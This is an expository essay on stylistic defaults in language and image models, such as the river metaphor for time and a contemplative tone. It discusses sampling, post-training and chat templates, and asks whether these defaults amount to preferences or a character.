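# Unprompted Aesthetic Defaults in Generative Models: What They Show About Learned Dispositions and What They Do to Human Culture

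## What an unprompted default is and how training produces one

Generative models are programs that produce text, images, sound or code in response to a request, called a prompt. A prompt rarely specifies every feature of the output. If someone asks for a short poem about autumn, the model has to determine the tone, the imagery and whether the lines rhyme. An unprompted default is a feature of style or subject that a model produces much more often than its alternatives when the prompt leaves the choice open.

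Metaphors for time are a well-studied example. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent the request "Write a metaphor about time" to 25 language models, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had another language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 604 (80.5%) used a river. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket (one answer can contain several metaphors). Among the 617 answers with only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

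Schaeffer and colleagues chose twelve topics before collecting any data. When they compared each model's answers with one another, time was the least varied topic, so repetition is easier to find there than in the others. Four answers in five is still a lot for a request with no right answer.

### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and an imaginary model that has a vocabulary of only four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. In a step called sampling, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. It then computes new probabilities for the next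 token. Because each token has a probability, so does each complete answer, and the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the answers it could give to a prompt.

Developers can adjust how the program draws each word. If it always takes the most likely word, the text is generic and repetitive, and the same prompt gives the same text every time. If it draws words exactly in proportion to their probabilities, it picks strange words too often, because there are so many of them that their small probabilities add up. Developers usually tune between the two by setting a temperature, written τ. The program divides the model's raw score for each word by τ before turning the scores into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescaling so that they sum to one. A temperature below 1 widens the gap between likely and unlikely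 words, and a temperature above 1 narrows it.

Suppose a model had only three metaphors for time, with probabilities of 45% for the river, 30% for the thief and 25% for the weaver. If we treat the choice of metaphor as a single draw, temperature changes these probabilities as follows.

| Temperature | River | Thief | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0% | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| 1 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% |
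| 0.5 | 57.0% | 25.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 11.1% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Lowering the temperature turns a 15-point lead into a near-constant choice, although the model's ranking of the metaphors is the same in every row. If two people each ask once, they will get the same metaphor about 36% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 96% of the time at 0.1.

Low temperature cannot explain the real river, though, because both research teams sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities as they are. For most models, they added only a rule that discards the least likely words. The lopsided odds were already in the models, so they must come from training and from what the prompt contains. Users also can't always flatten the odds by raising the temperature. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, lists temperature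 among the settings that this Anthropic model ignores.

### What the training stages do to the odds

Developers build a chatbot in stages, which Jurafsky and Martin describe. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. At each position, training raises the probability of the word that came next. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Phrases that are common in a given context tend to become probable there, and the metaphor of time as a river is very old. Schaeffer and colleagues trace it to Heraclitus.

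All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with fine-tuning on examples, in which the model still predicts the next word, but in a collection of instructions paired with suitable responses. This teaches it to answer a question, where a base model might add more questions. The examples also have a style, perhaps polite and neatly organized, which the model learns along with the task.

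Next, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that, without any restraint, this process puts all of the probability on the top-scoring answer, even if the second-best answer scores almost as well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

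The penalty does not protect variety if the raters themselves lean towards the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested for such a lean in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to call an answer more helpful when a base model gave its wording a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues then worked out what this does in training. Let α be the weight that raters give to typical wording and β the strength of the penalty. Among answers that are otherwise equally good, the fully trained model's probabilities are proportional to the starting model's probabilities raised to the power

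γ = 1 + α/β.

This is the temperature formula again, with γ in place of 1/τ. If, for illustration, α were 0.5 and β were 0.1, γ would be 6, and river's share in the toy model would rise from 45% to just under 90% with the temperature still at 1. So a mild taste among raters can produce a default that can't be detected from the sampling settings. The evidence for that taste is a little less certain than the algebra, because the more conventional of two equally correct answers can also be clearer, in which case raters were rewarding clarity too.

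The displaced alternatives remain in the model. Zhang and colleagues found that models asked to name a US state kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When the team instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of states with a probability for each, the probabilities came close to how often the states appear in a large collection of pretraining text. Researchers disagree about how much each training stage contributes. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that stock metaphors dominated even in base models when the prompt opened like an assistant's reply.

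Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, with a numerical encoding of the prompt steering each step. The starting noise introduces randomness, as word-by-word sampling does in text. Developers train these models on captioned pictures and often tune them afterwards on pictures that people found attractive. The closest equivalent to temperature is a setting called guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers each step. Stronger guidance makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but also look more alike. Captions are short, and one such as "a woman reading in a café" leaves out the light, the camera angle, the woman's age and the finish of the image, so defaults have to fill in far more of a picture than of a paragraph.

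### Why no output is wholly unprompted

The company behind a chatbot usually puts a system prompt before the user's words. The user does not see this text, which sets the model's role and tone. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long and includes an instruction to keep a warm and natural tone in emotional conversations. A user who attributes that warmth to the model's training could be seeing the effect of the instruction instead.

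Software also wraps the conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Fine-tuning uses the same layout, so the markers alone can trigger the assistant's habits. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) asked for a random news item 1,024 times with the template and 1,024 times without it. The items were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but covered sports, health, politics and other topics without it. Across five models and nine tasks, omitting the template gave more varied output in 41 of the 45 model-task combinations. Replacing the special markers with the plain words "user" and "assistant" recovered only part of the variety.

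Removing the chat template does not produce a neutral condition. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) came about as close to one as anyone could, by giving models no template and only an opening such as "Actually," or a few punctuation marks. But "Actually," already suggests that someone is talking. When Kwon and Zou restored the template around an opening like "Let's think step by step", the models often just generated a question about what the user would like to think about.

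The wording of the request also affects the default. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one that cast the model as a poet famous for startling imagery. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea for a topic fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers whose main idea the labeling model could identify. The share it could not classify roughly doubled, which makes the drop harder to interpret. A default therefore depends on the system prompt, template, wording and sampling setting as well as the model, and a percentage reported without these details is hard to interpret.

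### Variety within a model, across models and across people

Variety can be measured within one model, by comparing fifty of its metaphors, or across models, by comparing the typical answers of fifteen. Schaeffer and colleagues borrow this split from ecology, where a region can be rich in species because each meadow is, or because the meadows differ from one another. If each model repeated one answer but the answers differed between models, a person could still find variety by switching models. The river metaphor recurs both within models and across them.

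Researchers use the term output convergence for this similarity among answers to requests that many different answers would satisfy. To measure it, Jiang and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. Answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one open-ended request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as a river and a thief, because they share a topic and a register. This explains part of the similarity but not all of it, since the original answer pairs scored above 0.8 two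 to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

None of this shows whether models are narrower than people, since people might also describe time as a river. Nobody has a good human comparison for the time metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online participants but set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

For other tasks, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares the variety of models' answers with that of people's. It calculates how likely two independent answers are to match, or how similar they are on average, and divides the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people are, and 2 means it offers half as many effective choices. On survey questions, three of four small models had typical ratios between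 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the four ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one wrote more varied solutions than human programmers did. Further fine-tuning on human answers brought ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1. Narrowness is common, but it depends on the model and the task, and training does not always make it worse.

Variety across people is how much writing, drawing and speech differ across a whole population, with or without help from a model. Homogenization is a fall in this variety, and it can happen even when each work is as good as before or better. A person who asks a model for one metaphor and gets a river can't know that a river is the usual answer. The repetition is visible only when someone compares many people's results. How much of it reaches published work depends on how often people keep what the model gave them.

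### From a regularity to a character

Saying that these models like rivers could mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. The weakest meaning is a statistical regularity, which can be shown by counting. With a certain prompt and certain settings, the river appears in 80.5% of answers.

A learned disposition is a tendency, acquired in training, to act in a certain way across a range of circumstances. The term implies nothing about feeling or awareness. To show such a disposition here, a researcher would want to see the river metaphor recur when the request is reworded, when the chat template is removed, and in eulogies and short stories where nobody asked for a metaphor.

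To have a preference, a model must also be disposed to choose one option over another when both are available, including when the choice has consequences. Counting metaphors cannot establish this, because nobody asked the models to choose between a river and a glacier. A model could use river metaphors nine times in ten and still choose the glacier when offered both.

A character is a set of dispositions related closely enough that knowing some of them helps to predict the others. Suppose that models with a strong tendency towards rivers also ended their stories quietly and backed down early in arguments. If an observer who knew only about the rivers could predict the other two traits, that would be some evidence of a character. What would count as proof of a preference or a character is partly a philosophical question.

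Are a model's stable default choices evidence that it has learned preferences or a character, or do they only reflect what was frequent in the training text and what raters rewarded? And do the same defaults, repeated across hundreds of millions of users, narrow human culture over time?

Answering either question does not settle the other. The river might be a bare regularity that a few extra words in the prompt would break up, but it could still end up in many wedding speeches because most people never add those words. A model with a settled character might change culture little if writers routinely discarded its first suggestion, or if people spread their use across competing models with different characters. Experiments on models can address the first question, but the second requires measuring what people make with and without these tools.

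## When a stable style would count as evidence of a preference or a character

Critics often treat an author's style as evidence of what the author is like. The literary critic Ian Watt thought Henry James's vocabulary and syntax directly reflected his attitude to life. If this inference works for novelists, it might also work for a model that compares time to a river four times in five. Whether it does depends partly on what a style is, which philosophers of art disagree about.

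### Style and personality

The philosopher Richard Wollheim distinguished general style from individual style. As Riggle explains in *Personal Style and Artistic Style* (2015), a general style is just a set of features that works have in common. Rococo, for example, includes florid ornament, lively movement and asymmetrical patterns, and a painting with enough of these features is Rococo no matter who painted it.

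An individual style belongs to the artist and explains why the paintings look as they do. Wollheim thought it had to be psychologically real and stable, and had to guide the artist's work. In his account, a painter has concepts for thinking about materials, rules for using them (avoid outlines, keep to earth tones) and a disposition to follow those rules. An especially important kind of rule coordinates the others. Riggle imagines a painter who wants every canvas to be simple and clean, a goal that would explain both the missing outlines and the earth tones.

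Language models clearly have a general style. Anyone can count the rivers in their output, and since models from several companies produce them, the habit looks more like the style of a school than that of an artist. Individual style is harder to establish. Something in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) must make rivers likely, but the same is true of every regularity in its output, including its use of commas. Wollheim's account of individual style requires a single process that explains many features at once.

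Robinson (1985), in *Style and Personality in the Literary Work*, proposed that a style expresses the author's qualities of mind, attitudes, interests and character. Only long-standing traits count, not passing moods. In *Artistic style* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robinson adds that a feature can recur throughout an artist's work without being stylistic, if it does nothing to express the artist's character. For example, a painter's signed name appears on many canvases but usually reveals nothing about the painter's character. A word that a model uses often could likewise reveal nothing about the model's character.

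One problem for the theory is that artists often differ from the personality their work suggests. Robinson's own example is Tolstoy, who was arguably "querulous and intolerant" but wrote about the characters of *Anna Karenina* with great compassion. Robinson therefore moved from the real author to the implied author, the person the work seems to come from. A model can easily meet this condition, since a wistful essay implies a wistful writer no matter what produced it. But Hopkins and Riggle (2021), in *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals*, object that a merely implied personality is not psychologically real. So although this version of the theory fits models best, it supports no conclusion about what a model is like.

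Hopkins and Riggle think that style expresses the ideals an artist has for the work, such as making it bold, calm or clean. An ideal differs from a personality trait because it sets a standard. A painter who aims at calm and produces clutter has failed by her own standard, whereas a cheerful person who is gloomy one afternoon hasn't failed at anything. In a footnote, they leave open whether a computer could have a style in this sense, and suggest that we may find style in nonhuman output only by extension from the human case. One could still look for signs of a standard, for example by giving a model unsigned drafts to revise and checking whether it steers them all towards its usual tone.

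Riggle also describes an art student who learns to paint in a thousand ways, none of which appeals to him as his own. A base model is a little like this student, because it can continue a text in almost any style in its training data. Post-training then makes one style much more likely. This could be something like the student finding a way of painting that appeals to him, or it could just make certain phrases more likely.

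### What choices reveal

In a 1948 article, the American economist Paul Samuelson used the term "revealed preference" for his method of inferring people's preferences from their choices, without needing to know what they think or feel. Suppose a shopper buys apples when she could have bought pears for the same money. On Samuelson's approach, her purchase shows that she prefers apples. If she is consistent, she won't buy the pears on another day when she can still afford the apples.

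This approach suits language models because we can't observe their experiences, if they have any. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use it and take no position on whether models feel anything. They had each of 20 models carry out the tasks it picked, because what people say they would choose often differs from what they do.

Assigning a probability to every possible next word is not enough to make a model's unprompted default a choice of this kind. If it were, every word the model generates would reveal a preference, even "the", and the term "preference" would no longer distinguish anything.

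Even a real choice can be hard to interpret. In 1993 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who is offered fruit. She takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. Her choices look inconsistent, since she picks nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing, but they make sense once we know that she thinks it rude to take the last one. Sen had also argued, in *Rational Fools* (1977), that people sometimes choose out of commitment, against their own interests. The same choice can come from liking, manners or duty, and an observer who sees only the choice can't tell which.

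A model's choices are similarly hard to interpret. A model that picks a glacier over a river might do so because the request seemed to call for originality, or because the glacier was listed first. Wang and colleagues found large biases of this kind in several models, and had to separate them statistically from the effect of the options' content.

Choices also depend on what the chooser expects to happen. Jessica's blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) recounts a talk in which a speaker wanted to infer language models' values from their medical decisions and the beliefs they reported. A listener objected that models may not have beliefs as people do, and the speaker answered that human beliefs aren't so clear or consistent either. Uncertainty about a model's beliefs makes its choices hard to interpret. A model that chooses the river could be disposed towards rivers,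 or towards whatever it predicts readers will like. An experimenter could try to separate the two by telling the model that the reader is sick of rivers.

In experiments with people, money gives participants a reason to choose honestly. For a model, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the only stake is having to do the task it chooses. That matters to the model only if it already prefers some tasks to others, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. Making the model do the task is still better than asking hypothetical questions, because it measures what the model does.

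### Whether a model can want anything

Consistent choices will not persuade someone who thinks models can't want things. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about what wanting requires, and several of their positions now have versions for language models.

On a dispositional view, to believe or want something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends such a view of belief in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide that Robots "Believe"*. He argues that beliefs depend entirely on actual and potential behavior and conscious experience, along with passing cognitive states that we can understand in the same terms. On his view, the deep architecture of the brain or program is irrelevant. One reason to accept it is that people have always attributed beliefs to one another without knowing anything about neurons. Schwitzgebel concludes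 that robots and language models may soon have beliefs, or may already have them.

One objection is that his list includes experience. If belief requires consciousness, no amount of behavior will settle whether a model believes anything. The objection is weaker against a preference defined only as a disposition to choose, because that definition leaves out experience. A model could have such a preference and still lack desires in the full human sense.

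*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. Harvey Lederman and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have applied this view to the question of what ChatGPT wants. The best case for attributing desires to AI in this way comes from software agents, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). A coding agent divides a large goal into smaller ones, runs tests and changes its plan when a test fails. This behavior is hard to describe without mentioning a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein are still cautious, partly because the goal comes from the user's prompt and each session usually starts with no memory of the last.

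DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes mental states too freely. Lederman and Mahowald accept that, on this view, very simple creatures could have attitudes. Interpretationists can reply that attributing a desire is justified only if it explains more than a simpler hypothesis would. "This model wants to write about rivers" currently predicts little beyond what follows from "this model gives the word river a high probability after the word time." The desire would explain more if the model brought rivers into its writing in different ways, such as putting a dry riverbed in a desert story or choosing the title "Upstream" for an essay about memory. Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote, includes this flexibility. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about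 if one's beliefs were true.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, and two colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is better understood as playing a role. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The user asks the model to think of an object, then asks questions about it. If the user finally asks what the object is and regenerates the reply several times, the model can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. A person would have picked one object at the start. On this view, the model can likewise play many characters that fit the conversation so far, and sampling settles on one as the text continues.

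The tone of a model's prose can change with its persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to act as a judge. It introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI that could not give real legal advice. The team then shifted the model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with its usual assistant persona and repeated the request. This time the model wrote that it was the gavel and the scale of justice, forged in "the fires of the Legal Forge". After the shift, Gemma mostly used a mystical, theatrical voice, whatever its role. The sober tone therefore belongs to the network's usual persona, and the same network can present others.

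Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They offer two replies. One is that every session creates a separate agent, so an agent playing chess on Tuesday has no interest in the poetry of Monday's agent. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied behavior. The philosopher David Chalmers takes a position related to the first reply. His paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* holds that we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to particular conversations. They have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning we can interpret their behavior as if they had real ones.

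Neither reply fits a default very well. If each conversation had its own agent with its own desires, one might expect tastes to vary between conversations, but a default recurs across them. If the stable goal is to please the user, then the model's preference is for approval, and the river is only a means to it. The role-play view also has a gap, because an assistant persona that appears in nearly every conversation with the same tastes and manners can still count as a character. For prediction, how easily another persona can replace it matters more than whether we call it a role.

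### How far a default should move an observer

The preference hypothesis is that training left the model disposed to choose river metaphors even when others are available. The habit hypothesis is that training only made river metaphors likely in response to certain requests, because they were frequent in the text or because raters rewarded them. Both hypotheses treat training as the cause but differ over what it produced. Much of the dispute is about what we should expect to see if each were true.

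Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should shift belief between them:

odds after = odds before × P(default | preference) / P(default | habit).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the default would be if the model had the preference with how probable it would be if the model had only the habit. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| P(default \| preference) | P(default \| habit) | Likelihood ratio | Preference, starting from 50% | Preference, starting from 10% |
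|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 89% | 47% |

The river metaphor belongs near the top row because it is so old and common that a model with no preference would probably use it too. An observer who started at a 50% chance of a preference should end up barely above that. A default that was rare in the training text, and that raters had no reason to reward, would belong near the bottom row, but an observer who started at 10% would still think a preference slightly less likely than not.

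Asking the model for more metaphors does not help much. Five thousand would show more precisely than fifty how often the river appears, but both hypotheses predict that it appears often. An observer learns more from an observation that the two hypotheses predict differently. The observer can multiply the ratios from several such observations, provided that each one adds new information. Two independent tests with a ratio of 3 each would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 90%. If the second test only reworded the first, confidence should rise only to 75%.

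A good test can also give evidence against a preference. Using the numbers in the bottom row, an observer who looks for the default and doesn't find it should lower their confidence that the model has a preference from 50% to 18%.

### Five tests

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a paper by Friedman and Duede, lists conditions that a state inside a model should meet to count as a belief. For example, the state should occur across different domains, fit with the model's other states and help to generate output. Similar conditions make sense for preferences and character. Together with the arguments about style and choice, they suggest five tests for telling a preference from a habit.

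The easiest test is to change the wording of the prompt. A habit tied to a particular phrase should weaken when that phrase is removed, while a preference should persist. But a very common association, such as comparing time to a river, will also persist, because it appears in so many poems, sermons and song lyrics. The test is more informative in settings where people rarely use the default. It would be harder to attribute a river metaphor to frequency in an explanation of how a database records the time of each entry than in a eulogy.

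Another test is to tell the model not to use the default and see whether it persists, but the result is easy to misread. A model trained to follow instructions should comply even if it has a preference, and one that keeps producing rivers may have a habit it can't suppress, like a speaker who can't stop saying "um". What replaces the river may be more revealing. The habit hypothesis predicts the next most common metaphors, such as the sculptor or the pickpocket, whereas a run of tides, canals and leaking taps would suggest a broader disposition towards moving water. The experimenter could also check whether the river returns once the instruction no longer applies.

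The most direct test of preference is to offer the model a choice. The experimenter presents two images for a poem, a river and a glacier, in equally polished sentences, switches their order from trial to trial, and has the model write the rest of the poem around the one it picks. Habit can still explain some of the results, because training may also have made the model more likely to pick familiar options from a menu. The test is harder to pass by habit alone if choosing the river means doing a longer task. If a model that reliably chooses shorter tasks over longer ones accepts a longer one to keep the river, its disposition to choose the river outweighs its disposition to choose shorter tasks.

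A fourth test, which bears mainly on character, is whether the style is linked to other traits. If the rivers help an observer predict those traits, they do more than identify the model the way a signature identifies a painter. This test can't distinguish a character from a well-learned role, though, because traits also occur together in human writing. People who write wistful poems may tend to end them quietly, and a model could learn the whole type of author at once. Retraining a model on one trait and measuring the others would show whether the traits depend on each other. Choice matters less for character than for preference, so a model might fail the choice test and still have a character. The philosopher Arthur Danto held that artists don't pick their styles from a set of alternatives, since they can only paint in keeping with who they are.

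The last test is to trace the default to a cause in training. Outside researchers can rarely do this because it requires the training data or the reward model. Researchers with that access can remove the suspected cause, retrain the model and see whether the default disappears. They can also check whether the effect is broader than the cause. If raters rewarded the words "river of time" and the model now produces those words, the reward explains the result without any preference. If the same reward also changed which stories the model wrote, the model would have learned something more general.

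### Whether a known cause explains a preference away

Many people would say that once we know why a model produces a default, we know it never had a preference. Some chatbots' habit of mentioning goblins, for instance, has a known cause in training. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, which undermines a conclusion by showing that we would have seen the same evidence even if the conclusion were false.

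The argument does show that the river is poor evidence of a preference if frequency alone would have produced it, as in the top row of the table. But it doesn't show that a disposition with a known cause in training can't be a preference, though people often conclude this. The same reasoning would rule out most human preferences. The psychologist Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people come to like unfamiliar words and symbols more simply by seeing them more often. Someone who loves the food she grew up with really does like it, even though her taste has an obvious cause.

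Goldstein and Levinstein reply similarly to the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only reproduce statistical patterns from their training text. They point out that human thinking also relies heavily on learned patterns, so the important question is what abilities the training produced. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) answers several debunking arguments about minds in language models. It argues that the everyday practice of attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to these systems gives some reason to think they have them, though further evidence can override it. It recommends much more caution about consciousness.

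The comparison with human tastes is limited. The woman orders the food of her childhood, pays extra for it and complains when a restaurant ruins it. All of this is evidence that she likes it, and learning where her taste came from doesn't weaken that evidence. With the river, our only evidence is how often the model uses it, so if another cause explains that frequency, we have nothing else to support a preference. Evidence from the other four tests would make the model's case more like hers.

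A missing explanation is not strong evidence of a preference or a character either. Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences they measured emergent because training objectives do not easily explain them. But they had no base models to compare, so they could not check which preferences came from pretraining.

Some philosophers would add that a taste is fully one's own only if one endorses it. Riggle gives the example of a compulsive liar who wishes he were different. His urge to lie is a lasting part of his psychology and helps to characterize him even though he disowns it. Similarly, a model that generates criticism of the river as a cliché and then uses it again still has the disposition to use it. The criticism is also weak evidence that the model rejects the cliché, because training produced the criticism too, and it could itself be a default.

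## What models write when the topic and style are left open

A request for a metaphor about time fixes the subject and the form, so the model supplies little beyond the image. Researchers have also tried prompts that leave nearly everything open. Kwon and Zou removed the usual assistant setting and counted the subjects that came up. Wang and colleagues kept the assistant and told it to write whatever it wanted. The results seem contradictory at first, because the models wrote about many subjects in one experiment and in a single mood in the other.

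### Continuing from a bare opening

Kwon and Zou wrote 36 openings that name no subject, such as "Let's break this down.", "Shall we explore something?" and "This article presents,". Some were only punctuation. Kwon and Zou gave these openings, without a chat template, to 16 models with public weights from four families: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Each model produced 16,000 continuations, 256,000 in total. About 7% of the texts got stuck repeating a phrase, and the team cut them off where the repetition began. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, then assigned each text a broad subject and a narrower topic.

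The texts ranged from archaeology to cooking, and 123 subjects came up at least 50 times. GPT-OSS had the clearest default in the study, which was to write about technical subjects. It produced programming in 27.1% of its texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Those two subjects together made up 22.7% of Qwen's texts, 19.9% of DeepSeek's and less of Llama's. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%, with psychology and philosophy close behind. DeepSeek produced religious text more often than the other families did, but at 4.6% of its output, religion was not its default.

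The narrower topics look like traces of training material. GPT-OSS often generated algorithm problems, including one that seems to come from a programming contest for students. DeepSeek's most frequent programming topic was Fortran, a language from the 1950s. Qwen produced many multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that its developers trained it on a lot of them. How often a model writes about a topic is weak evidence of its ability in that topic. Under 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts were about law, but it does not necessarily do worse than the others on legal tests.

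GPT-OSS-120B assigned all of these labels, so Kwon and Zou checked them by having Claude 4.5 Opus and a Gemini 2.5 model relabel 32,768 of the texts. The two models agreed with its subject labels 75% and 72% of the time, respectively. Programming and mathematics together made up more than half of GPT-OSS's texts whichever model did the labeling, so that result seems reliable. Small differences, such as DeepSeek's 4.6% against Qwen's 2.6% for religion, are less certain.

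The openings named no subject, but they also influenced what the models wrote about. Those that sounded like the start of an article led to more medicine and biology, while punctuation and phrases like "Actually," led to more mathematics and programming. The results barely changed when Kwon and Zou split the openings into random halves, but each half had the same mix of styles, and a different mix would have produced different percentages.

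### Essays on any subject

Wang and colleagues gave 20 models from ten companies a prompt that began "Write about anything you want" and promised complete freedom of topic, format and style. Each model wrote 20 pieces, and Llama 3.3 70B described the tone of each piece in its own words. It called 336 of the 400 pieces (84%) "contemplative". The next most common labels were "whimsical" (19 pieces) and "lyrical" (17). The models rarely produced informational or instructive writing, although that is most of what people use them for.

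The pieces varied much more in subject than in tone. Memory was the most common theme, but only 38 pieces were about it, and 28 were about attention. Others dealt with silence, stillness, imperfection or the ordinary. All these subjects are abstract and suit a reflective essay, but none is as dominant as the river is among metaphors for time.

The 84% figure depends on one labeler, which was also one of the 20 models. "Contemplative" is broad enough to cover both a sad essay about a dead parent and a cheerful one about mending socks. A second labeler or a few human readers could show how much the pieces have in common.

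There is also no human comparison. If 400 people were asked to write about anything they liked, many might also write a reflective personal essay, because that is a familiar response to an open prompt. The figure therefore shows that the models resemble one another in tone, not that they are more contemplative than people. All the prompts were in English, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models show different cultural tendencies in different languages.

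In a separate experiment, researchers told the same models that they had some free time and gave them a computer terminal, web search and a tool for opening web pages. Sessions lasted up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw the Mandelbrot set, a kind of fractal, or to run Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often got confused by the tools and stopped early.

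Wang and colleagues conclude that models converge when they write but diverge when they have tools. Some of the divergence reflects differences in skill, since a model has to be able to operate the terminal to draw a fractal with it. And even with tools, the models from Anthropic and Google converged on the same few classics of recreational programming.

Little of the contemplative mood carried over to the free-time sessions. Some models used them for creative writing, but the most frequent topics were computational and scientific. If the essays came from a general disposition towards contemplation, one might expect more models to search for poems about memory or read about silence. The mood seems to appear mainly when models are given an open invitation to write.

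### Why the two experiments disagree

Both studies included GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and Wang and colleagues found similar themes across the models they studied. The choice of models is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

A better explanation is that the prompts set up different situations. Without a chat template, the model has only a fragment of text, and it continues with the kind of document that might contain that fragment, such as an exam paper, a sermon or a page of code. With the template, the prompt invites an assistant to do as it likes. The model then generates what such an assistant would plausibly write, and reflective essays about memory fit that role well.

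Kwon and Zou have some direct evidence for this. They asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time, with and without the template, keeping the wording and sampling settings the same. The answers were mostly rivers and weavers with the template, and included many more mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows without it. They presented this as a two-dimensional plot with examples, so the size of the change is hard to judge. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such plots keep only 25% to 41% of the variation in the answers. The direction does match the earlier finding by Yun and colleagues that requests for a random news item gave more varied results without a template.

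All 16 of Kwon and Zou's models had been post-trained, however, and removing the template does not undo that, so their output is not what a base model would produce. GPT-OSS's contest problems, for example, could easily come from later training in reasoning.

The studies also measured different things. Kwon and Zou recorded subjects, while Wang and colleagues mostly emphasized tone. Some of Llama's literary and philosophical texts may have been contemplative too, but nobody counted how many. To settle this, someone would have to give the same models both kinds of prompt, with and without the template, and label every text for subject and tone.

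If the persona explanation is right, the contemplative tone is a default of the assistant, not of the network in every setting. The tone could still be part of the assistant's character.

### Similar answers from different companies

Most people ask for something more specific than an essay on any subject. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests sent to a chatbot and tested models on 100 of them. They found high similarity scores, and models from different companies sometimes used the same words. When asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave the same slogan when asked for a motto about success and wealth, though this is less surprising because they come from the same company.

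Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the models' answers overlap. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had produced them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model answered. So the models overlap a good deal but remain partly distinct.

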